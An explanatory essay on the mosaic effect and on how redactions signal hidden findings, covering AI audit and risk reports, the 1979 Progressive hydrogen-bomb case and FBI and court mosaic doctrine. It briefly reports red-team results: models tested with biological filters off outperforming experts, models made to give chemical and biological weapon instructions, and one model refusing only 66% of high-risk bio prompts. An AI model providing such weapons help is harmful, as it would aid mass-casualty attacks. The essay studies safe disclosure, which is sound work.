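# The mosaic effect and redaction as a signal: withholding hazardous details from technical reports and AI audits

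## Two ways that a withheld detail leaks

An AI audit report presents an outside assessor's findings on an AI system or the company that develops it. Some findings would be dangerous to publish in full. Suppose an assessor tests a new model in twenty areas of possible misuse and finds that in one, a branch of biology, the model gave help that someone planning an attack could use. The assessor publishes that conclusion but redacts (removes before release) the questions, the model's answers, and the name of the organism. Redaction is the usual compromise between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

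A reader may find enough harmless detail in the rest of the report, or in other publications, to work out what the assessor removed. The redactions themselves can also reveal information. For example, if they all appear in the paragraphs on one laboratory step, the reader knows which step mattered. Nuclear agencies, intelligence services, census offices and software firms all faced both problems before AI auditors did.

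### What the reports contain, and why parts are missing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard report for audits of the most capable AI systems. The report would set out the audit's scope (including anything the auditor left out, and why), the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and the recommended fixes. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would see the full text. Other employees and government bodies could see a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary, which the auditor would confirm is fair.

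Some outside assessments already reach the public. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with the filter on biological content switched off, and reported that the model beat every human expert on its fixed question sets. The UK government's AI Security Institute had previously shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) later reported that the institute said it had got AI systems to share instructions for making chemical and biological weapons. The statement identifies the kind of help and the field, but includes nothing that would let a reader repeat the test.

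Developers also publish their own accounts, such as risk reports and system cards, and face the same choice. They withhold hazardous capability details, which are specifics about what a model can do, and how testers got it to do it, that would help someone cause serious harm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, gives as examples detailed information on acquiring a weapon, on completing a critical part of an attack, or on a specific pathogen where few people know the facts.

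They propose a form of managed access, in which only vetted people see the withheld details, under agreed conditions. The developer gives the omitted material to an independent body, and the published report includes that body's statement about it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted copy of one of Anthropic's risk reports. Other readers cannot see the test, so they have to trust that the developer omitted details out of caution and not for convenience. As an example of misplaced trust, McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

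### The mosaic effect

The mosaic effect occurs when separately harmless details, once combined, reveal something harmful. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Mosaic effect*, a glossary entry that credits the US Department of Health and Human Services, applies the term to anonymised data, where several innocuous datasets can together identify a person. (American courts use "mosaic theory" for a related argument about official secrets.)

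Rollings and Oard (2025) describe an example in *Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk*. In 1987 William Cockell sent a classified message to Colin Powell, and the US government later released it twice with different redactions. One version left in a reference to restructuring Egypt's military debt. The other removed the reference to Egypt but left in a question about whether the American aircraft carriers in the Mediterranean were nuclear. A couple of years before the message, the Washington Post had reported that Egypt had let a nuclear-powered US Navy ship through the Suez Canal for the first time. A reviewer or an editor had cleared each of these three pieces, but together they suggest that the message discussed how debt relief might secure passage for nuclear-powered ships.

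Reviewers miss such combinations because they usually judge each document alone. Even a reviewer who looks for them controls only a small part of the evidence, since nobody can recall what is already public. Rollings and Oard measured how much this matters using 4,000 trivia questions whose answers depend on combining Wikipedia paragraphs, treating each answer as a secret. For each question, nine paragraphs counted as already public and one as awaiting review, and only one sentence could be deleted from the paragraph under review. The best question-answering system they tried, Beam Retriever, got 2,722 answers right with nothing deleted. For 639 of those questions, deleting a particular sentence made it fail. No single deletion did so for the other 2,083, because the system could answer without any of the paragraphs, or the nine public paragraphs were enough, or another sentence in the reviewed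 paragraph gave the same information.

Checking that one system cannot recover a redacted secret also shows rather little about whether another system can. Deletions that had defeated the August 2024 version of GPT-4o defeated Beam Retriever in only 285 of the 639 cases where some deletion could defeat it. The test used trivia questions with one-sentence redactions, so the percentages will not carry over to a report on weapons. But the redactor of such a report faces the same problem, since a reader may use any tool and any outside source.

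When the published details are numbers, combining them can reveal a withheld number exactly. A reconstruction attack solves for individual records from many published totals, much like solving simultaneous equations. Statistical offices use complementary suppression against the simplest version of this attack. They withhold additional figures so that nobody can find the first withheld figure by subtraction.

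### Redaction as a signal

The other inference starts from the decision to remove something. A redaction is marked if the reader can see it, as with a black bar or a footnote stating that text is missing, and unmarked if it leaves no visible trace in the released text. Wellerstein (2013), in *The Problem of Redaction*, a historian's essay on nuclear secrecy, points out how much a marked redaction reveals. The reader gets the context of the secret and its approximate length, and the bar draws attention to the interesting part of the page. A word left beside the bar can show whether the missing noun is singular or plural. One of Wellerstein's readers had received a business document in which someone had replaced each letter of people's names with an X, which revealed the length of every first and last name. Recovering removed text, or narrowing down what it could be, is called deredaction.

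Recommended practice for redacting AI reports also gives away some information. McCaslin and colleagues print a made-up example of a biological test question with bracketed notes where text is missing. One note gives the number of missing protocol steps, four, and their length, about 600 words. The question hides the pathogen completely, but a note in the answer identifies it as a virus. Outside experts need such notes to get some idea of how hard the question is, but the notes also narrow down what the missing text could be.

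*The Redactor's Dilemma* (Sanchez, 2009) describes a real case that contains both inferences. The American Civil Liberties Union had used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain government templates for court applications to track mobile phones. In a template from Nevada, someone had blacked out part of a footnote that merely reproduced a federal statute. The citation was still legible, so Sanchez looked up the passage, which covered telephone numbers and temporarily assigned network addresses. The law was already public, but he inferred from the redaction that the technique the government wanted to conceal relied on that clause.

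Sanchez then compared templates in which different redactors had cut different lines, and guessed that investigators were using the moment when a phone passes from one mast to the next to estimate a target's direction and speed. He called this speculative, and a commenter doubted that these handoffs add any information beyond signal strength. Even if the guess is wrong, redactors face a real dilemma. An attentive reader may combine a harmless clue with others if it is left in, but if it is cut, a reader who recovers it some other way knows that it matters.

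The two inferences use different knowledge. A reader assembling a mosaic needs to understand the subject, such as virology or naval diplomacy, and could reason the same way if the author had never written the missing passage. Reading a redaction as a signal requires a theory of the redactor, meaning some idea of the rule that would lead a sensible person to cut one line and keep another. This can work even when the remaining text contains no clue to the secret. Removing more text, the obvious defence against the mosaic effect, can therefore make the signal stronger.

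### How much a gap gives away

Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. The odds that a claim is true after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by how many times more often that evidence turns up when the claim is true than when it is false.

A hypothetical auditor publishes reports that do not state which areas produced dangerous findings. The reports cover 2,000 test areas, and 100 of them (5%) have such a finding. The auditor redacts text from 90% of the areas with a finding and, for ordinary reasons such as trade secrets, from 10% of the areas without one. That makes 90 redacted areas with a finding and 190 without. A reader who sees a redaction should therefore put the chance of a finding at 90 in 280, or about 32%. In terms of the rule, the odds start at 1 to 19 and a redaction is nine times as common where there is a finding, so the new odds are 9 to 19.

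Now suppose the auditor prints "public safety" beside the removed text, and this label appears in 90% of areas with a finding and only 1% of areas without one. False alarms drop from 190 to 19, and the chance that a labeled area has a finding rises to about 83%.

| What the reader sees | Areas with a finding | Areas without | Chance of a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
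| Text removed, no reason given | 90 | 190 | about 32% |
| Text removed, "public safety" label | 90 | 19 | about 83% |
| Nothing removed | 10 | 1,710 | about 0.6% |

In the last row, an area with nothing removed falls from 5% to about 0.6%. Chapters with no redactions therefore also help someone searching for a dangerous capability, who can rule them out.

An honest explanation can thus leak more than the black bar. Real labels may be vaguer than the invented one. For example, the notice in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 gives misuse risk or commercial sensitivity as the reason for its redactions. Real readers also have to guess the rates. Redactors are not always hiding much, and Wellerstein remarks that learning what was under the bar can be quite anticlimactic.

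In the example, a redaction is informative only because the two rates differ. If the auditor removed text equally often from both kinds of area, the reader's estimate of the chance of a finding would stay at 5% after seeing a redaction. Giving the same answer in different situations so that readers can't tell them apart is called pooling. One example is the neither-confirm-nor-deny response, known in the United States as a Glomar response, which doesn't reveal whether the requested information exists. Jacob Wintersmith, commenting on Sanchez's post, proposed a cruder method, a second pass that blacks out random passages. If that raised the redaction rate in harmless areas from 10% to 50%, an unlabeled redaction would mean only about a 9% chance of a finding. But half of the harmless areas would then be missing text that outside experts could have used.

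Current guidance for AI developers works against pooling because it lets disclosure depend on the result. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025 by an industry body of AI developers, sorts information from biological tests into a public tier, a tier for trusted networks and a private tier. For four of the eleven kinds of information in the public tier, including the models tested and the main findings, the tier may change with the result. If a model has crossed a capability threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private. If the developer claims that a model lacks a capability, some experts want more disclosure than usual, so that outsiders can check the claim. Both recommendations are reasonable, but together they let a reader who knows the guidance take a thin report as bad news.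 The Forum reduces this problem by recommending that the overall risk level be public regardless. When a developer publishes it, a redaction adds little about whether there was a finding, but may still show which part of the tests produced it.

### Bostrom's information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for these harms. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He sorts the hazards first by how the information travels:

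- A data hazard lies in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without the details. Proof that something is possible can be enough to set a capable person to work.
- An attention hazard is the risk that drawing attention to an idea helps a wrongdoer choose it, even if the idea is already public.
- A template hazard comes from an example that others can imitate.
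- A signaling hazard comes from behaviour that reveals a hidden quality of the person behind it.
- An evocation hazard comes from the manner of telling, as when a vivid description sets off a harmful state of mind that dry prose would not.

Bostrom also classifies information hazards by their effect, from adversarial risks, where information makes an enemy stronger, to risks to markets and risks from information technology. He does not try to estimate how common or serious each hazard is, so an auditor cannot decide whether to publish from the typology alone.

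Bostrom's attention hazard bears most directly on redaction. There are countless ways to do harm, and an adversary has to find the ones most likely to work, so anything that singles out a few of them saves effort. Bostrom adds that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. He reserves the term "signaling hazard" for what an act reveals about the sender, whereas a black bar in an audit report mostly reveals something about the file.

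A report can also create an attention hazard even when it redacts nothing. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that this OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best performers refuse over 90%. The figure helps readers judge the model's safeguards, but a would-be attacker can also use it to find a model that refuses less often. The Frontier Model Forum warns against drawing undue attention to especially vulnerable models, but accepts naming a model that is already publicly available, because outside security experts can then help fix the problem.

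When a finding is published in part, readers may be able to work out withheld details from the remaining text, and they may also learn something from the gap itself. In the Nevada template, which has a blacked-out footnote, readers could work out the wording of a public law from the remaining text. They could also tell from the redaction which clause of that law the investigators relied on.

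## The Progressive case: a hydrogen bomb article built from open sources

In March 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop The Progressive, a small left-wing monthly, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, was a freelance writer and peace activist who had never held a security clearance. Government lawyers used the mosaic effect as a legal claim, arguing that he had produced a secret by combining facts that were partly public. The way they pursued the claim then signalled to readers which of his guesses were right.

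### How Morland assembled the article

The magazine's editors, Erwin Knoll and Samuel Day, commissioned the piece in 1978 to challenge official secrecy. Morland had a degree in economics and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. Over about six months he read published material, visited weapons plants and interviewed government employees with the Department of Energy's permission, usually telling them who he was and what he was writing. At his request, Congressman Ronald Dellums sent the department a list of questions about plutonium production, and the department classified the questions.

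The magazine's introduction to Morland's *The H-Bomb Secret* called his sources a "mosaic of information". One piece was a chance remark by a student whose name he didn't ask. The remark made little impression on him at the time but later helped him solve the problem. The introduction also said that people who knew the weapons programme but were not free to discuss it openly had confirmed the report. Someone who assembles a guess from open sources still has to check it, and Morland seems to have had help with that step.

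The government came to suspect that Morland had received much more help than that. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979), a Washington Post report, quotes an appeal brief claiming that he could write accurately only because someone with access to classified material had given him "significant guidance". The evidence it describes is ambiguous. Officials grew more suspicious when Joe Manning of the Milwaukee Sentinel wrote hydrogen bomb stories that repeated some of Morland's mistakes. Manning said he had found his material on library shelves, and his managing editor pointed out that two writers using the same public sources could make the same mistakes.

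### The injunction

On 27 February 1979 the Department of Energy received a copy from Day, who asked it to check the article's technical accuracy. The department's reviewers decided that a significant portion was Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear secrets, according to the judge, Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. An assistant secretary, Duane Sewell, offered to help rewrite those passages so that the rest could appear. Readers of that version might never have known that anything was missing. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March. Warren issued a temporary order the next day and, on 26 March, a preliminary injunction barring publication until the court decided the case.

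The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data to include all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified it. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) explains that this definition applies whatever the source of the data. A private citizen's own idea can therefore be "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment they have it.

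The government also claimed the right to classify information from the public domain if, "when drawn together, synthesized and collated", it threatened immediate and irreparable harm to the country. On this view, a court should compare the practical effect of the new disclosure with that of earlier ones, rather than only ask whether each fact had appeared before. The government's lawyers maintained that the article also contained a core of information that nobody had published.

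Warren accepted both claims. He found that the article contained vital concepts he could not find in public sources, and that nobody had published so complete and accurate an account of the scattered public facts. Because he relied on both findings, his ruling only weakly supports the idea that a compilation of purely public facts can be secret. The House committee took him to mean that Morland's way of compiling and analysing the information was decisive, which leaves out his finding about unpublished concepts.

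Warren's reasoning rested partly on Morland's skill in recognising which facts were relevant and in asking the right questions or guessing well. Warren compared him to the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the yield of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in Life magazine. Very few of the magazine's readers could have done that calculation.

Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large industrial base and a team of able scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country move faster by giving it a "ticket to by-pass blind alleys". As an example, he recalled that a French team in the late 1930s had made an elementary oversight about nuclear chain reactions, which no physicist noticed for about a year. He reasoned that a later court could correct a wrongful ban, whereas nobody could undo a nuclear war if he wrongly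 allowed publication. He also saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

The defence argued that the article contained no secrets because any diligent person could find or deduce its contents. It cited *United States v. Heine*, a 1945 case about a man who had sent Germany reports on the American aircraft industry. Heine had condensed them from magazines, catalogues, correspondence and conversations at the New York World's Fair, and the appeals court ruled that espionage law did not cover information in the public domain. In reply, the government cited a freedom-of-information ruling that an expert's ability to work out deleted names does not make those names public.

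The experts also disagreed about the facts. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, swore for the government that the public literature did not reveal the concepts, and that he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programme knew them. A defence affidavit reprinted in *The United States vs. The Progressive* claimed that someone with "an unexceptional knowledge of physics" could deduce the basic principles from widely available information. Some evidence from outside the court favours Bethe. George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had for years challenged his graduate students to design a workable hydrogen bomb, and none had succeeded. The defence experts had seen Morland's article, and a deduction looks much easier to someone who already knows the answer. Warren decided on written statements, so neither side could cross-examine the other's experts.

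### How the lawsuit confirmed the article

The Department of Energy's security rules forbade its weapons experts to confirm or deny the accuracy of any public article on weapon design. This is a form of pooling. The government gave up its protection when it sued, because readers could infer that it had little reason to suppress a badly mistaken article. Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, had used the same inference in a contest to design a hydrogen bomb. The winner would be the first entrant whose design the department classified.

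The court papers confirmed much more than the lawsuit alone did. In a public affidavit, Defense Secretary Harold Brown swore that the article's description of the basic principles was generally correct. Jack Rosengren, a consultant to the department, swore that the article went far beyond any other publication in identifying the design used in the US stockpile. The department had judged Rosengren's affidavit unclassified, but the House Committee on Government Operations thought both affidavits should apparently have been secret and called their release a serious breach of security.

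Four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory who had submitted affidavits in the case worked out how the public papers fitted together and explained it in an April 1979 letter to Senator John Glenn. The Michigan Daily, a student newspaper, later printed the letter beside an unrelated editorial, *Dubious energy relief* (1979). Three of the scientists had already observed, in a public affidavit, that a diagram in a published reference work resembled the one the government wanted to suppress in Morland's article. When Rosengren confirmed Morland's diagram in his own affidavit, he also confirmed the published one. A reader who had never seen the article could combine the two affidavits and learn which published diagram to trust.

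Rosengren also compared the design with the alternatives. The government's whole argument was that a foreign weapons programme would save the most effort by learning which of many possible designs to pursue. If that was true, his comparison offered some of the same saving. (The four scientists doubted the argument, but they held the government to it.)

Theodore Postol, one of the four, had written an affidavit in two parts. The government classified the second part, which tried to show how certain concepts in the article followed from elementary physics and public information. But the public part still listed the references with specific page numbers, so readers could find the sources for the reasoning the government had withheld. Officials refused to delete the page numbers even after a warning.

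The letter pointed out that the government had now confirmed the accuracy of bootleg copies of the article, some of which had already reached Australia. Its writers wondered whether the government had done this deliberately, to make the article seem more dangerous and win a legal precedent, though they had no proof. The department classified the letter. Seven newspapers printed it anyway, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

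### How further publication ended the case

The defence tried to have the injunction lifted after Dmitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, found detailed weapons reports on the shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government said it had declassified them by mistake. It reclassified the reports and closed the library, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. In June, in a secret opinion that the defendants could not read, Warren ruled that declassifying the documents by mistake did not put them in the public domain.

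On 27 August Hansen wrote to members of Congress and several newspapers about what he had deduced from public sources. He had not seen Morland's article, and his design was not as good, but the House committee reported that his letter disclosed substantially the same Restricted Data. On 15 September the government obtained an order to stop The Daily Californian, a student-run newspaper in Berkeley, from printing the letter. The next day the Madison Press Connection, a Wisconsin newspaper, printed it. The government had not known that the Wisconsin paper had a copy. On 17 September the Justice Department dropped both cases.

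Hansen may not have worked out the contents of his letter independently. Babcock and O'Toole reported that officials saw "significant language similarities" between parts of it and the government's secret court briefs. The government also told the court that some of its secret filings were more sensitive than the article. If the letter drew on the secret briefs, then the leak that ended the lawsuit came from documents written for it. The magazine's lawyers denied breaking the court's secrecy order, and the government prosecuted no one.

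The Progressive published Morland's article unchanged in November 1979. A month later Morland published corrections, using information he had gathered during the case from Hansen's letter and one of the Los Alamos reports. The corrections made the public account more accurate than the one the government had tried to stop.

No higher court decided whether a compilation of public facts can be secret. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October 1979 in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. A settlement in September 1980 released about 95% of the sealed papers. The department still told Congress that the Atomic Energy Act had been an effective legal mechanism. Representative Paul McCloskey disagreed and told the department's witnesses that the Act "didn't suppress the information".

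### Two earlier tests of open sources

Morland interviewed insiders, so his article is a poor test of what published sources alone can reveal. Two earlier projects relied more strictly on published science, but both concerned the atomic bomb rather than the hydrogen bomb.

In late 1945 a group of physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, led by William Stephens, set out to write a more technical version of the Smyth Report, the US government's official account of the wartime bomb project. None of them had worked on that project. They wanted to show that outsiders could explain the bomb from published papers and basic physics, and that there was therefore no secret to protect. They independently worked out an idea behind one of the wartime bombs, and the government kept that idea classified until 1951.

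Officials asked the physicists to remove that part of the manuscript. They particularly objected that the draft called the secret idea by its name, although the name was a common technical term found in any good dictionary. The physicists agreed, and the book came out in late 1948, two years after they wrote the draft, with a chapter on weapon design that stops abruptly. They admitted that some of their estimates depended on measurements they did not have. They had guessed an important idea but were still far from a reliable design.

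In the 1960s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, ran a more controlled test. Its Nth Country Experiment was meant to find out whether a small country could design a nuclear weapon with a militarily significant yield. Starting in May 1964, the laboratory paid three physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to try. They could use only unclassified information, with basic computing and technical support. The experiment ended in April 1967, after three person-years of work. The laboratory's weapons experts apparently judged the design credible, but the public summary of the experiment is too heavily redacted to be certain.

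The Livermore result is the stronger evidence, because experienced weapon designers assessed the outcome. It also shows that competent newcomers can work out a secret that no published source states. But the physicists produced only a design, and a country that wanted a weapon would still have had to obtain the material and build it.

### Assembled knowledge and the ability to build

In *How not to redact a warhead*, the historian Wellerstein (2021) objects more broadly to worrying about such disclosures. He discusses a 1999 Los Alamos report whose redactor had covered secret passages with white paper before photocopying them. The covered material showed through faintly, and a Reddit user found that adjusting the contrast revealed outlines of modern warheads. Wellerstein doubts that this did any harm. He knows of no case in which such a slip helped an aspiring nuclear state or an established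 rival, because making a working weapon takes far more than a slip reveals, and spies have obtained much better information. He thinks the more likely harm is political, since members of Congress may seize on such mistakes and officials may respond by restricting useful knowledge.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 fits his view. The House Committee on Government Operations observed that the treaty was designed to control the materials for atomic bombs, which was in effect a concession that the knowledge was already public.

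Still, Wellerstein's evidence is that he has not found a case, and a secret weapons programme that benefited from a slip would have little reason to record it where a historian could look. His point also does not address Warren's concern, which was that the article might help a capable country succeed sooner. A disclosure can save such a country a year of failed attempts even if most of the work remains. Nobody has measured whether Morland's article did so.

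The House committee's report includes a case in which secrecy itself alerted a future nuclear state. In April 1940 American scientists agreed to stop publishing papers that might help Germany develop a bomb. Early in 1942 G. N. Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, looked through American and British journals and found nothing on nuclear fission, and the names of the leading researchers had disappeared. He concluded that the research had become secret and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build a uranium bomb without delay. By October the Soviet Union had chosen a physicist to lead a bomb project, though this sequence does not prove that Flyorov's letter caused the decision. The missing papers gave him no technical help, but he could infer from their absence that the Americans took the subject seriously.

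Wellerstein's objection also depends on how much work remains once someone has the secret, which for a hydrogen bomb includes building an industry. In its brief to Warren, the Federation of American Scientists warned that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. If someone needs only modest equipment to use a missing detail, that detail may be most of what they lack.

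## Operation Mosaic: the FBI's test and the courts' use of the theory

Around the time of the Progressive lawsuit, the FBI ran a test it called Operation Mosaic to see whether readers could work out its secrets by combining files it had already released under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. FBI director William Webster described the test in a 1982 article, but the FBI seems never to have published the results. By then, American courts had begun to accept the risk of such combining as grounds for keeping records secret.

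### What Webster claimed

*Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*, a 2019 opinion from the D.C. Circuit appeals court, summarises the article. Webster warned that a requester could learn about sensitive FBI sources or investigations by combining harmless-looking information with personal knowledge or records released at another time. He thought the effect was perhaps greatest in organised crime and foreign counterintelligence work. That is plausible, because a crime boss or a foreign intelligence officer knows things an ordinary reader of the files doesn't, such as who met whom.

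Gradecki (2016) gave a little more detail in *Operation Mosaic*, a request to the FBI for its records of the test. She wrote that the FBI had used previously released documents and concluded that together they could reveal an informant's identity or details of an investigation. She cited a speech Webster gave to bar association presidents in August 1981, and added that no details or results had become public. Outsiders therefore don't know which documents the FBI used, who tried to piece them together, or how often those people were right.

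The FBI told Gradecki that it had no responsive documents, but this does not prove that no records exist. *Attorney General's Memorandum on the 1986 Amendments* (Meese, 1987) explains that a 1986 law lets the FBI give a "no records" reply about foreign counterintelligence files if their existence is classified. But Webster had announced the test publicly, so the FBI would have gained little by hiding that it had happened. It seems more likely that the files were lost, destroyed or badly indexed.

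Webster also had a reason to present the result strongly, since he wanted Congress to protect more of the FBI's files. His claim about Operation Mosaic may well be true, but it rests on his word. When the House's Government Information and Individual Rights Subcommittee discussed the issue with him, Congress's auditors had been unable to measure the total effect of the disclosure laws on FBI investigations. In 1981 he told a Senate subcommittee, partly in closed session, that sophisticated requesters were using FOIA to gather sensitive information. The hearing record includes about fifty pages of examples of harm to law enforcement, and Congress broadened the exemptions in 1986.

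### The 2019 opinion

Ryan Shapiro, who began requesting such records as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked the FBI for everything it had on "Operation Mosaic" and "mosaic study". The FBI told him that no records met his request for "mosaic study". But he had also asked for records of how the FBI had handled his requests, and in response it sent him a "search slip", a spreadsheet of preliminary results that listed 28 files as responsive or potentially responsive.

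The FBI said that these files were irrelevant or that it had legally destroyed them. It did not explain how it had decided that any file was irrelevant, or how it knew that others no longer existed. For some files, whose numbers it had redacted, it did not disclose which explanation applied. The D.C. Circuit ruled that this was not enough and sent the case back to the lower court.

A separate full-text search of FBI documents found "Operation Mosaic" in five files. Two concerned a human trafficking case in which "Mosaic" was part of a business's name. The FBI described the other three only as counterintelligence and organised crime information. Shapiro pointed out that Webster had thought the mosaic effect greatest in these two fields, and the judges agreed that the FBI needed to explain why the files had nothing to do with Webster's test.

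The judges repeated Webster's account of the test without assessing it, because the appeal was about whether the FBI had searched properly and explained itself, so their opinion is not evidence that the test succeeded. But Shapiro's argument is itself a small mosaic, because he compared the "no records" reply with the search slip, and a vague description of three files with a sentence in an old article. The judges remarked that the FBI might not have had to release the slip. It is still unknown whether his inference about the three files is correct, because that depends on what they contain.

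### How courts adopted the theory

In the D.C. Circuit's *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), opponents of the Vietnam War sued over the interception of their messages. The government would neither confirm nor deny that the National Security Agency (NSA) had acquired the messages, and the judges upheld that refusal. The court compared modern intelligence work to building a mosaic from thousands of harmless-looking pieces.

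The judges in Halkin also described a specific inference that a plaintiff and any foreign organisation he had written to could draw. They would know which communications channel they had used, so if the government confirmed that the NSA had their messages, they would learn that the agency could intercept that channel. The organisation would also have reason to suspect that it was a target. Later lawyers tended to quote the general comparison with a mosaic instead of this much more specific inference.

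Two years later, in *Halperin v. CIA*, the same court compared a piece of intelligence to one in a jigsaw puzzle, which may help someone place other pieces even if it looks unimportant alone. Webster quoted that line in his article. The Supreme Court accepted the idea in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The requesters wanted the names of the researchers and institutions that had worked on MKULTRA, a secret CIA programme on controlling human behaviour, and the Court let the agency withhold both. Even a harmless-looking detail such as an institution's name may identify a researcher to someone who knows who worked there, and on what.

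The government relied on the theory more often after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory*. The D.C. Circuit used the theory to uphold the Justice Department's refusal to release information about hundreds of people detained after the attacks. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, used it to uphold the closing of immigration hearings for such detainees. It reasoned that evidence presented at a hearing could help terrorists find better ways to evade detection, and that missing evidence could reveal what investigators had not yet discovered.

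Courts often accept these claims because they defer to agencies on national security. The Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004) describes a case in which the CIA argued that its budget figure, combined with public information, would tell adversaries too much about trends. The judge felt bound to accept the agency's view. The guide also lists people whose opinions judges had rejected in secrecy cases, including a retired CIA historian and a former ambassador who had written some of the disputed records. Such people are among the few outsiders who could judge what a well-informed reader would infer. A ruling that an agency may withhold a record is therefore weak evidence that anyone could have used the record as the agency feared.

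Some rulings identify who could connect the details. A Department of Justice digest of decisions from 1982 quotes an appeals court on documents that, even after redaction, would have identified an informant to the requester and others with specific knowledge of the incidents. Other courts have accepted broader assurances. The Department of Justice's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2020) summarizes a district court ruling in which the judge accepted the withholding of a category of records after the FBI had reviewed every document with the mosaic effect in mind. The reviewers may have been careful, but they already knew what they were trying to protect.

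### When a compilation becomes classified

Under a separate rule, section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship. That association or relationship must itself meet the standard for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it. For example, a depot's delivery records, guard rota and list of spare parts might each be unclassified, but together they could show that the depot stores a particular weapon.

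This rule is more demanding than a general appeal to the mosaic effect because it requires an official to have a particular association in mind. It also deals with an easier problem, because a reviewer can read the whole compilation and check whether the association appears. When an agency withholds a single record, most of the other pieces may be in old newspapers or in a requester's memory, where the reviewer cannot look.

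### Pozen's objection

In a 2005 article in the Yale Law Journal, the legal scholar David Pozen called the theory essentially valid as a description of a real kind of inference, but argued that in practice the government used it in ways that nobody could falsify and that invited overbreadth and abuse. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, similarly argues that the theory is uncontroversial as a fact about the world, but becomes controversial when the government uses it to justify withholding information, silencing people or collecting their data.

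A claim is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would count against it. An agency makes such a claim when it withholds a record because some adversary might one day combine it with other facts, but names neither the adversary nor the facts. While the record stays secret, nobody can observe what would have happened after its release. If the agency releases it and no harm is apparent, the adversary may have exploited it unnoticed or may still lack one of the other facts.

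The Third Circuit's reasoning about immigration hearings has the same weakness. If both the evidence presented and the evidence left out can help terrorists, no hearing is safe to open, whatever evidence is presented. Each inference is still possible, and the Soviet physicist Flyorov did learn something from the absence of American papers on fission.

The theory is also easy to apply too broadly, because almost any fact could belong to some mosaic. Showing that a record looks harmless doesn't rebut the claim, since the theory is about records that look harmless. According to Midpage, for example, a court rejected the FBI's blanket policy of withholding its search slips, and the FBI then made a narrower claim about 42 named responses. In 2017, federal judge Randolph Moss ruled that the FBI could withhold them case by case. The test, according to FOIA Advisor (2017), was whether a savvy requester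 could use a slip to build a mosaic that revealed protected information. The narrower claim may still have been wrong about some of the 42 responses, but someone could examine each one.

Agencies can reply that they don't know what an adversary already has and can't take back a record once it is public. Both points are true and justify some caution, but they apply equally to every record an agency holds, so they don't help distinguish dangerous records from harmless ones.

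### What would make a mosaic claim testable

In a hypothetical case, the FBI has released a memo in which an informant describes a meeting attended by ten of a criminal gang's 40 members. It is now considering releasing a second memo, in which the same informant describes another meeting, attended by eight members. Only two people attended both meetings. A journalist who doesn't know who attended would learn almost nothing about the informant's identity from the two memos. The gang's leader, who does know, could use the second memo to cut the list of suspects from ten to two.

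This claim specifies the other piece (the first memo), the inference (the informant is one of two people) and the reader (someone who knows who attended both meetings). It could also be wrong. If seven people had attended both meetings, the second memo would only cut the list from ten to seven. If the leader suspected everyone on the list equally, the chance of picking the informant would rise from 10% to about 14%, not 50%. The FBI would have a much weaker reason to withhold the memo.

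The FBI could run such a test in private. It could give both memos to agents who know the gang but not who the informant is, and ask them to name the informant. A second group of agents would get only the first memo. The difference between the groups' results would show how much the second memo adds. The FBI would also have to count wrong names, since a gang may act on a mistaken guess.

The agents must not know the informant's name beforehand, or they would have the same advantage as the defence experts in the Progressive case. Nothing public shows whether Operation Mosaic took this precaution. Livermore's Nth Country Experiment was closer to a proper test, because its physicists had no weapons experience. Rollings and Oard made their trivia experiment stricter still by fixing both the other pieces and the reader in advance.

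A failed attempt would be evidence that a release is safe, but not proof, because another reader may know more. The agency would then have to explain what a better-informed reader could add.

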